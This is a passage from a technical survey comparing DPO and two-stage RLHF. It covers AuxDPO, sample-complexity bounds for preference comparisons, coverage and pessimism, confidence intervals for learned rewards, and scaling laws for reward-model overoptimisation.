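Held-out comparisons would give little sign of the problem. In the third row, the policy's implicit reward is still higher for the response that raters usually prefer in 50 of every 60 comparisons. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a near-optimal DPO loss guarantees near-optimal accuracy of this kind, but they warn that such accuracy does not show that the policy's responses have improved.

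The failure also depends on where the comparisons came from. If the pairs were drawn independently from the uniform reference, all pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy. But datasets often come from other models, as the previous section explained. Collecting comparisons online would fix most of the problem here. With pairs drawn from the current policy, DPO would settle at θ ≈ −0.87, with a mean reward of 1.36.

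A policy with two free parameters could represent all three rewards and eliminate the error. Wills and colleagues distinguish this kind of misspecification from preferences that no set of scores can represent, such as cyclic ones, where a larger model does not help.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' proposed fix, AuxDPO, relies on β being large. The policy then stays close to the reference, and small parameter changes have nearly linear effects on log-probabilities. In this regime, adding an offset δ(y) to the reward leaves the RLHF policy unchanged if

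E[δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0, with y drawn from π_ref.

The gradient ∇log π_ref(y) describes how each parameter affects the log-probability of y. The condition means that the offsets do not favour any change the policy can make.

AuxDPO fits one offset per response along with the policy, using the loss

−log σ( r_π(y_w) − r_π(y_l) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l) ),

and a penalty for breaking the condition. The offsets can account for preferences that the policy cannot express, so the policy no longer has to distort itself to fit them.

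In the example, the gradients for a1, a2 and a3 are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires a1 and a2 to have the same offset. The reward gap between them must then come from the policy, so 2θ = −1 and θ = −0.5. The offset for a3 accounts for the reward gaps between a3 and the other two. AuxDPO reaches a mean reward of 1.20 whether all pairs are equally common or a1–a3 dominates. In the second case, IPO reaches only 0.97, as does DPOP, a variant of DPO that also rewards a high probability for the preferred response.

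AuxDPO still falls well short of two-stage RLHF's 1.42 because the linear approximation is poor at β = 1. At β = 10 the two methods nearly agree, with θ at −0.050 and −0.053, but the penalty is so strong that mean reward rises only to about 1.02.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. One version was trained on UltraFeedback and the other on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro.

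| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

They also measured how often each model scored the preferred response above the rejected one, on MMLU-Pro and the preference benchmark RewardBench 2. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. After training on UltraFeedback, for example, the smallest model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 18% with AuxDPO and fell by 8% with DPO. AuxDPO also had a clear lead when the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small add-on to it, which fits the explanation that AuxDPO compensates for a limited policy.

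It is less clear why AuxDPO helps when the whole network is trained. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the condition on the dataset, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that rewards non-zero offsets, so the offsets in these runs do not exactly match those in the theory. Part of the gain might come from something else, such as the offsets absorbing noise in individual labels.

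The language-model tests also omit two-stage RLHF, the method that AuxDPO is meant to match. AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the eight processors, compared with at most 29 GiB for DPO.

### When each method wins

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider limits on the reward model as well as the policy. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and score each policy by its true mean reward minus the KL penalty.

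| Reward model | Policy class | Which method does better | What online DPO adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Neither: both return π⋆ | The same final policy, by a different path |
| Adequate | Limited | RLHF is at least as good | Sometimes nothing |
| Limited | Adequate | DPO is at least as good | Nothing, since DPO already returns π⋆ |
| Limited | Limited | Either; equal if the limits match | Can beat both |

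Shi and colleagues' example of a limited policy uses the same one-parameter policy as before, but a1 and a2 both have reward 1 and a3 has reward 0. Comparisons of a1 with a3 raise θ exactly as much as comparisons of a2 with a3 lower it, so DPO leaves the policy uniform, with a score of 0.67 at β = 0.1. RLHF learns the rewards and can avoid a3 by nearly always answering a1, or nearly always a2, for a score of 0.89. Online DPO does not help, because a uniform policy keeps generating the same balanced pairs. It did help in the earlier counterexample, where an unbalanced dataset caused much of the damage.

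**Limited reward model.** Here the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must score a3 halfway between a1 and a2. The best fit gives all three the same reward. RLHF then has nothing to optimise and stays at 0.67, while DPO finds π⋆ and scores 0.96. The length-only reward model in the first section is another example.

When the policy and the reward model are both too limited, but the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, DPO and two-stage RLHF solve the same fitting problem and return the same policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) had already shown that matching policy and reward classes lead to equal performance. Shi and colleagues add that online DPO can do better than both methods, because it fits the reward on responses that the current policy produces. A developer could also refit a separate reward model to fresh comparisons,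 so this advantage comes from the new data more than from DPO.

When the policy and the reward model are limited in different ways, either DPO or RLHF can perform better, and a more flexible reward model does not always help. In one of the paper's examples, the more flexible reward model learns reward differences twice as large as the true ones. RLHF then pushes the constrained policy too far and performs worse than DPO.

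Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using a gold reward model for harmlessness. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited. Online DPO won when only the reward model was limited and when both were. But online DPO obtained new gold labels during training, while the limited reward model was trained on a fixed dataset, so those two wins may not be due to the difference in capacity alone.

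### Why the policy may be harder to learn than the reward

Developers have often used a reward model much smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. Shi and colleagues argue that this can work because the policy has a harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to what may follow it.

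Suppose a response has two tokens and β = 1. If the first token is A, the reward is 2 or 0, each with probability one half under the reference policy. If it is B, the reward is always 1. The mean rewards are equal, but the optimal policy can favour the continuation of A that earns 2, so the value of choosing A is log((e² + 1)/2) ≈ 1.43, compared with 1 for B. A policy must learn these values, which depend on the reference policy as well as the reward.

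A reward with a simple structure can therefore correspond to a policy without one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggested that two-stage RLHF benefits from this, and Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which it provably does. The reward for the first token has d feature weights, of which only k are non-zero. The second token's features also carry information about the first token, spread over many weights. The reward model can use this information directly. In the policy, its contribution is the same for every possible second token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The first-token weights then have to account for it, so they are no longer sparse.

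With n comparisons, the mean squared errors in the estimated reward differences are

- at most of order √(k log d / n) for a reward model with a penalty that favours sparse weights,
- at least of order d/n for DPO.

With d = 4,096 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, the rates at 20,000 comparisons are 0.06 for the reward model and 0.20 for DPO. The two rates are equal at n = d²/(k log d), or about 200,000 comparisons. Beyond that point the proof no longer shows an advantage for RLHF, but the reward model need not do worse than DPO, because fitting it by ordinary maximum likelihood also achieves a rate of d/n.

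The guarantee for the final policy is weaker. RLHF's shortfall is at most of order (k log d / n)^(1/4), and DPO's is at least of order d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Ignoring those factors as well, the bounds favour RLHF only below about 15,000 comparisons. The construction is also quite special, because every response in the dataset repeats one token and the second-token weights are known in advance. A version of DPO that computed the extra weights from the features beforehand could exploit the sparsity too.

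In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, GPT-2 Large learned the gold preferences better when trained as a reward model than when trained with DPO, especially when data were scarce. This result agrees with the theory but does not show that sparsity caused the difference.

### Different dimensions and different rates

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the methods without assuming sparsity. Their reward is linear in d_R features, and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to the rescaling. They find that, apart from the effect of the KL penalty, the shortfall in true reward with n comparisons is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. They conclude that RLHF does better with little data and DPO with a lot. For d_R = d_P = 4,096 and β = 0.1, the two rates are equal at about 410,000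 comparisons.

That conclusion is doubtful when the reward and the policy use the same features. Both methods then fit the same logistic regression and, apart from limits on the size of the weights, return the same policy. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in sample complexity in this case. The different rates must come from how Nika and colleagues analyse the two methods.

Their point about dimension is more robust. If the developer sets β to about √(d_P/n), DPO's rate becomes √(d_P/n), so when the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO's shortfall is about twice RLHF's. They also find that a reward outside the linear class adds a constant error to RLHF's bound, while the developer can shrink the corresponding term in DPO's bound by lowering β as n grows. This finding agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a limited reward model and, like that result,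 assumes that the policy class contains π⋆.

### Which assumptions hold for large networks

Gopalan and colleagues' projection result holds for any policy class, not just linear ones, and so does the guarantee that RLHF with an exact reward and exact optimisation returns the best available policy. But the specific rates depend on linear models with fixed features. Training a whole network changes its features, so those rates are at most a rough guide.

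The large-β assumption matters mainly for AuxDPO. Even β = 1 was too small for the approximation to hold in the three-response example, and some recent RLHF work sets β to zero.

It is doubtful that either method can be optimised exactly, but RLHF's advantage with a limited policy depends more on exact optimisation. In the example where a1 and a2 are equally good, the gradient of the RLHF objective is zero at the uniform policy. Exact gradient ascent starting there would never move, although the noise from sampling responses would probably move it away.

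Researchers disagree about whether a large network is limited in the relevant sense. Gopalan and colleagues point out that it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs. Yang and colleagues expect the resulting error to be small for overparameterised networks. Both could be right, because a network may be flexible enough to fit every comparison in its training set and still change the probabilities of other responses in ways that the comparisons don't constrain.

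Shi and colleagues cite larger experiments that fit their four cases. In several, RLHF beat DPO when the reward model was good, whereas in Rafailov and colleagues' original tests, DPO beat PPO when PPO used a fairly weak reward model. But PPO generates new responses to train on and ordinary DPO does not, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of limited models from the effect of different training data.

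## How many comparisons a fixed dataset needs

Suppose raters compare the same two responses repeatedly, and a developer wants to know whether they really prefer one of them. The usual test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when opinion is evenly split, and detects a real preference 80% of the time. If raters choose the better response with probability p, this takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4(p − 0.5)²)

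labels, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the two percentages. A 55% preference takes about 780 labels. A 73% preference, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, takes about 37.

Collecting 780 labels for every pair would be too expensive for any developer. A reward model instead pools labels from many pairs, so the number of labels needed depends on how much each one contributes to the shared estimate.

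### The information in one comparison

Let Δ be the reward of y₁ minus that of y₂, so that the rater picks y₁ with probability p = σ(Δ). The log-likelihood of one label has derivative 1 − p with respect to Δ if the rater picks y₁, and −p otherwise. This derivative has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), which is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a label determines Δ. After m labels, the standard error of the estimate of Δ is about 1/√(m p(1 − p)).

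In the linear model, Δ = η·u, where η holds the weights and u is the difference between the two responses' features. Liu and colleagues show that the information from one comparison is the matrix p(1 − p)uuᵀ, or p(1 − p)u² if there is only one feature. A comparison is most informative when the two responses have very different features but raters find it hard to choose between them. Raters also split evenly between two nearly identical responses, but u is then close to zero, so the label adds almost no information.

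| Reward gap | p | p(1 − p) | Labels to detect the preference | Labels to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | – | 400 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 37 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 14 | 950 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 8 | 5,700 |

Large gaps are hard to measure, even though they are easy to detect. At a gap of 4, a label carries about a fourteenth of the information it carries at a gap of 0. Only one label in 56 favours the worse response, and the size of the gap has to be inferred from those few labels.

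For large gaps, p(1 − p) is close to e^(−Δ), so each extra unit of reward gap multiplies the number of labels needed by almost 2.7. A theorem that covers every possible dataset must also cover one in which all the gaps are as large as possible, which is why bounds in this field grow exponentially with the range of the reward.

Real datasets are usually much more informative than that. If all raters share one Bradley–Terry reward, two of them agree about a pair with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, which would put the average of p(1 − p) at 0.135, more than half its maximum.

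### A guarantee for linear rewards

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues mentioned in the first section can now be stated more exactly. Suppose the reward is linear in d features, the feature vectors have length at most L, and the weight vector has length at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate η̂ satisfies

‖η̂ − η‖_Σ ≤ c √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)),

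and c is a constant. The number γ is the information p(1 − p) at a reward gap of G. Zhu and colleagues set G to LB for pairs and to 2LB for rankings. The larger value is safer, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB.

The norm on the left is

‖e‖_Σ = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (e·uᵢ)² ),

where uᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i. It is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The theorem therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those that raters compared, and gives no guarantee for other pairs.

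Classical large-sample theory gives a better idea of typical numbers. If p(1 − p) were 0.135 for every pair, the mean squared error would be about d/(0.135n). With 4,096 features, an error of 0.5 would take about 120,000 comparisons, and an error of 0.1 about 3 million. Setting c = 1 and G = 4 in the theorem gives 1.3 billion for an error of 0.1. Much of the difference arises because the theorem assumes the least informative comparisons possible. It also contains 1/γ² where the large-sample variance would contain 1/γ, because in effect it combines the lowest possible information with the highest possible noise. Learning a reward that depends on only a few features can take far fewer comparisons, as in the sparse example of the previous section.

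### Why a good fit can still give a bad policy

The three responses from the first section have true rewards of 1 for a1, 2 for a2 and 0 for a3. If raters make 10,000 comparisons between a1 and a2 but only four between a1 and a3, a3 could win three of those four by luck. The fitted reward of a3 would then be log 3 ≈ 1.10 above that of a1, while that of a2 would correctly be about 1.00 above. A policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward would choose a3, the worst of the three.

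The error in the norm above is still only about 0.04, because a3 appears in so few comparisons. One such response has a 6% chance of winning three or more of its four comparisons. With ten equally bad and equally rare responses, the chance that at least one does so is 47%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. A language model can produce an enormous number of rare responses, and optimisation picks out those whose rewards the model overestimates most.

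Pessimism addresses this by optimising a lower confidence bound on the reward. In the example, the standard error for a2 is 0.02, so the lower end of its 95% interval is 0.96 above a1. For a3, the standard error is about 1.15 and the lower end is 1.16 below a1, so the pessimistic choice is a2.

Zhu and colleagues apply this to whole policies. They take all the weight vectors within the theorem's error bound of η̂, give each policy its lowest expected reward over that set, and choose the policy for which this is highest. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, they measure each policy's average features relative to a baseline vector v. Their guarantee is that the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

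c √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · Λ, where Λ = ‖Σ^(−1/2)(E[φ(x, π⋆(x))] − v)‖,

Σ is the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ, and π⋆ here always gives the response with the highest true reward. (If the comparisons leave some weights undetermined, the formula needs a small correction.)

The coverage factor Λ is large when the best policy's responses differ from the baseline in ways that the compared responses rarely differed from each other. Suppose each response's score is a separate parameter, the baseline is a1, and comparisons of a1 with the best response make up a share q of the dataset. Then Λ = 1/√q. If q is 1%, Λ is 10, and reaching a given accuracy takes 100 times as many comparisons as it would if every comparison were of that pair. Coverage of bad responses does not enter the formula, because pessimism already steers the policy away from poorly covered responses. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no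 method can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times Λ√(d/n) on every problem with coverage factor Λ.

Pessimism does not help on every problem, however. A pessimistic method will avoid the best response if raters rarely compared it. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) cites a result that, for simple fixed-data problems, the greedy rule's worst-case performance over all problems is as good as that of a pessimistic rule. Pessimism has an advantage when the data cover the best policy, which depends on the developer having collected sensible responses.

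Computing these confidence sets is impractical for a large network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the dataset covers. Chen and colleagues' monograph on the statistics of reinforcement learning describes a more direct substitute, value-incentivized preference optimization. Its version for fixed datasets penalises any reward function under which an optimised policy would greatly outscore a fixed policy. This is equivalent to subtracting from the DPO loss a multiple of the average log-probability that the trained policy assigns to the fixed policy's responses, which discourages training from making those responses unlikely.

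### When the better response is almost never sampled

A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio C = max π⋆(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the policy that generated the compared responses. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the better one has a reward 1 higher but a probability of only 0.001 under μ. If both sides of each comparison are drawn from μ, only about one comparison in 500 contains both responses. The others compare a response with itself and provide no information. A set of 1,000 comparisons has a 14% chance of containing no useful pair, and collecting 37 useful labels takes about 18,500 comparisons.

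*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proofs that use a two-response problem of this kind to show that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with 1/β.

The loss from missing the better response depends on β. If μ is also the reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy gives that response a probability of only 0.003, and the unchanged reference policy scores 0.0007 below the optimum on the penalised objective. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.96, so C is about 960, and the reference policy scores 0.31 below the optimum. A strong KL penalty thus reduces the data needed partly because the optimal policy improves less on the reference.

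### Fast and slow rates

For a policy that simply maximises reward, the worst-case shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. With 100 labels on one pair of responses, the standard error of a small reward gap is about 0.2. If the true gap is also 0.2, a developer picks the worse response about 16% of the time, for an average loss of 0.03. With 10,000 labels, that gap would be easy to detect, but a gap of 0.02 would be as hard to detect as the 0.2 gap was with 100 labels. The average loss would then be 0.003, so a hundred times as much data reduces the loss tenfold.

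In these calculations, the problem becomes harder as the dataset grows. If the problem is fixed, the chance of a wrong choice falls much faster. For linear rewards, Chen and Tan give a method whose expected loss falls exponentially in n divided by a hardness parameter. This parameter depends on the gap between the best response and each of the others.

For the KL-penalised objective, recent work finds a worst-case loss of order 1/n. The reason follows from the first section, where the objective equalled a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π⋆). An error e(y) in the fitted reward changes the policy's log-probabilities by e(y)/β, apart from a constant. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the variance of that change, so the loss is about

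Var(e) / (2β).

Since e shrinks like 1/√n, its variance shrinks like 1/n. The penalty makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward, so a small error no longer switches the policy from one response to another.

The faster rate applies only to the penalised objective. The next table uses the three-response example with β = 1, a uniform reference policy, and a fitted reward for a2 that is too low.

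| Error in the reward of a2 | Loss in the penalised objective | Loss in mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 0.0046 | 0.058 |

Halving the error in the estimated reward cuts the loss in the objective to a quarter but only halves the loss in mean reward. A policy optimised for an underestimated reward stays closer to the reference policy, and its lower KL penalty offsets nearly all the lost reward. A developer who cares about reward and treats the penalty only as a safeguard should not expect the loss in mean reward to shrink as 1/n.

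Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine both rates for a table of S prompts with A possible responses each, when the reference policy generated the data. Their method subtracts from each response's average observed reward a penalty that shrinks with the square root of its count, then uses the result in the formula for π⋆. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss is of the order of the smaller of

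SAC/(βn) and √(SAC/n),

and no method can do better in the worst case. The change from the slow rate to the fast one comes at about n = SAC/β², when the loss is about β. For 100 prompts, ten responses each, C = 10 and β = 0.1, this happens at about a million samples. A loss of 0.01 then takes about 10 million samples, compared with 100 million at the slow rate.

The hardest problems under a strong KL penalty differ from those under a weak one. When the penalty is strong, the optimal policy gives many responses substantial probability, so the learner has to estimate all their rewards, and the errors add up. When it is weak, the hard cases have several equally good responses among slightly worse ones. Without a penalty, the learner would need to find only one of the best responses, but the KL-penalised optimum spreads its probability over all of them.

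Liu expresses the result as a sample size of about KC/(ε · max{ε, β}) for a loss of ε, where K is the number of prompt–response pairs. For tasks with several steps and random transitions, Liu's lower bound contains an extra factor of H³, where H is the effective number of steps, so ten steps multiply the bound by 1,000. A pessimistic method matches this bound when β is at least 1.4H, which is a very strong penalty for rewards of at most 1 per step.

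Both of these papers assume that the learner observes a noisy numerical reward for each response. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) use comparisons instead and also obtain a loss of order 1/(βn), but with an extra factor of e^B for rewards between 0 and B, which is the same exponential dependence on reward range as before. When a privacy mechanism flips each label with probability f, they find that n labels are as informative as about (1 − 2f)²n ordinary ones, the same reduction as in the bound for robust DPO.

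Lowering β therefore raises the data requirement in two ways. It increases the factor 1/β, and it can worsen coverage, because π⋆ may be up to e^(B/β) times as likely as the reference policy to give a particular response. Ji and colleagues list an earlier result that achieves the 1/n rate from comparisons without pessimism, but with a factor of e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. That factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

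### A lower limit for fixed comparisons

Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from comparisons between responses of a fixed policy, including DPO and two-stage RLHF. Their coverage constant C is large enough that, for any weighted sum of the features, the variance under π⋆ is at most C times the variance under every sampling policy within a distance R of π⋆. For a problem with d responses, the worst-case KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂), where π̂ is the learned policy, is at least of the order of min(C/n, 1/d²).

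In their hardest case, the sampling policy almost always gives one response, while the optimal policy is nearly uniform. C is then about e^R, where R is roughly the reward gap divided by β. With ten responses and R = 10, reducing the KL divergence to 0.001 takes about 22 million comparisons, ignoring constants. A starting model that already gives good responses reasonably often would need far fewer. The bound still shows that a better loss function cannot remove the coverage factor if the comparisons stay fixed. Collecting new comparisons from the improved policy can remove it.

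### Confidence intervals for learned rewards

In large samples, the error in η̂ is approximately normal, with a covariance matrix equal to the inverse of the total Fisher information. For a new pair with feature difference u, the 95% interval for the reward gap is

η̂·u ± 1.96 √(uᵀ I⁻¹ u),

where I sums p(1 − p)uᵢuᵢᵀ over the dataset. If a2 beats a1 in 73 of 100 comparisons, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.44, which corresponds to win rates between 63% and 81%.

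This formula assumes that the model is correct and that all raters share it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives intervals for data in which raters differ. The variance includes an extra term because estimating the differences between raters uses some of the information in the labels. Ignoring that term would make the intervals too narrow. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the estimate converges to the closest Bradley–Terry reward, and a narrow interval around it can exclude the true preference.

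Standard intervals also assume that earlier labels did not influence which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose raters are evenly split between a new response and an old one. A developer collects ten labels, stops if the new response wins fewer than five, and otherwise collects ten more. The new response's observed win rate then averages 46.9% rather than the true 50%, because collection stops after an unlucky first batch but a lucky one is averaged with ten more labels. Adaptive collection also makes the amount of data on each response random and dependent on earlier labels, so the normal approximation can fail even in large samples.

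One remedy is to choose some of the comparisons at random. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) first mixes random choices with the option that currently looks best, then chooses only the option that looks best. It proves that the estimates remain asymptotically normal even though the labels are dependent. Chen and colleagues report that some algorithms that choose options by their upper confidence bounds also permit valid confidence intervals in simpler problems. Liu and colleagues consider valid inference largely an open problem when rewards depend on the prompt, collection is adaptive and raters differ.

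Choosing a response after seeing the fitted rewards causes a similar error, even when the data were collected at random. If ten responses are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, the highest estimate is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. An ordinary confidence interval for that response does not account for the selection, but Zhu and colleagues' confidence set does, because it covers all responses at once.

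Researchers use approximations for neural reward models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) freezes the language model and applies a normal approximation to a final layer of about 512 parameters. This takes little compute, but it treats the features as known, so it omits uncertainty about whether they suit the task. *RewardUQ* (2026) argues that a reward model's confidence bounds should be judged by their calibration as well as by how accurately the model predicts preferences. Even if the bounds are calibrated on familiar pairs, they may not hold for the responses an optimised policy produces.

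### Networks with billions of parameters

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear theory to nonlinear rewards. Its bound shrinks to zero at a rate of √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters, whereas Zhu and colleagues' nonlinear bound does not shrink to zero however many comparisons there are.

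For each comparison, the new bound uses the difference between the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the parameters. These differences take the place of u and form a d × d matrix like Σ. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, α, must be positive, so that every change in the parameters alters at least one predicted reward gap. Chen and colleagues call their bound empty if α is zero.

Each comparison can raise the rank of the matrix by at most one, so α is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its 33,000 prompts yielded at most about 1.2 million pairs. A constant added to the network's output cancels in every comparison, so a single output bias makes α zero however much data there is. The paper's experiment omits that bias and starts with 100 comparisons for 84 parameters.

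A reward model can be accurate even when the bound is empty, because many different parameter settings can give nearly the same rewards, and a developer needs only the rewards. Bounds such as that of Wu and colleagues account for this by counting how many meaningfully different reward functions the model can express. But for a neural network, the logarithm of that count, as usually calculated, grows with the number of parameters and again exceeds the number of comparisons.

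The linear bounds are more useful if the developer freezes the language model and trains only a final layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 features and GPT-3 has 12,288, far fewer than their parameters and well within the size of real datasets. Zhu and colleagues add that the features of meaningful text usually vary in relatively few directions, which would reduce the effective dimension further. Training the whole network changes the features, so neither d nor the coverage factor is known in advance.

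For such a network, the theory is more useful for deciding which comparisons are worth having than for estimating how many are needed. The arguments about nearly unanimous labels and missing responses do not depend on the number of parameters, but researchers have to measure how much another 10,000 comparisons would improve accuracy.

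## How much improvement more comparisons buy

The bounds in the previous section measure how far a learned policy falls short of the best one. A developer deciding whether to pay for another 100,000 comparisons is more interested in how much they will raise the policy's true reward. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error in a linear reward, but the policy's gain over its starting point can grow much more slowly than that suggests.

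### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring true reward after training requires judgements of many new responses, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-reward response always marked as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

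One of their two methods was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Here N measures how hard the developer optimises, and it has an exact equivalent in KL divergence. Let u be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws its density is Nu^(N−1), so, if there are no ties,

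KL = ∫ Nu^(N−1) log(Nu^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This is 0 for N = 1, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

As the KL divergence grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL and the gold reward set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted best were

- d(a − b d) for best-of-N,
- d(a − b log d) for PPO,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-N reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, or N ≈ 1,400. At a KL divergence of 25 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well at N = 60,000.

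Larger proxy reward models reached higher peak gold rewards. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early and did not increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

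In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not help. The coefficients a and b varied less regularly with dataset size than with proxy size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula relating them to dataset size.

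### A law for comparisons and KL together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose such a formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat training as selection from a large stock of responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (In this section σ is the spread of true rewards, not the logistic function.) Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so each comparison is useful for more prompts when p is larger. The developer picks n pairs of responses without knowing anything about their rewards, and raters label the pairs. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the labels, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy must not exceed K.

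The trained policy's expected gain over μ is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

Either K or n can limit the gain. With K = 5, the gain cannot exceed 3.2σ, however many comparisons there are. With no limit on K, the gain depends on the number of comparisons, as the next table shows. The last column gives the gain from a scheme explained below when labels have no noise.

| Comparisons | Upper limit, p = 0.01 | Upper limit, p = 1 | Achievable, p = 1 |
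|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.9σ | 2.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 4.9σ | 3.0σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 5.4σ | 3.3σ |

If the gain is proportional to √(log n), going from a thousand to a million comparisons multiplies it by only √2 ≈ 1.4, because log n doubles. By the same rule, a developer with 100,000 comparisons would need about 1.1 million to increase the gain by 10%.

**The limit from K.** For any quantity f, a standard inequality gives

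E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[e^f],

where the first expectation is under the trained policy and the second under the reference policy. Take f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Because the reference policy ignores rewards, R is normal under it, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

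**The limit from n.** The n pairs contain at most 2n different responses, of which at most 2pn suit the prompt on average. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward remains μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the largest amount by which a suitable, compared response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R−μ)) over those responses,

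e^(t E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pn e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pn) e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

This second limit would hold even if each label revealed the exact rewards of both responses. The growth is slow because very good responses are rare, not because the labels are noisy. The best of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5σ above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9σ above it.

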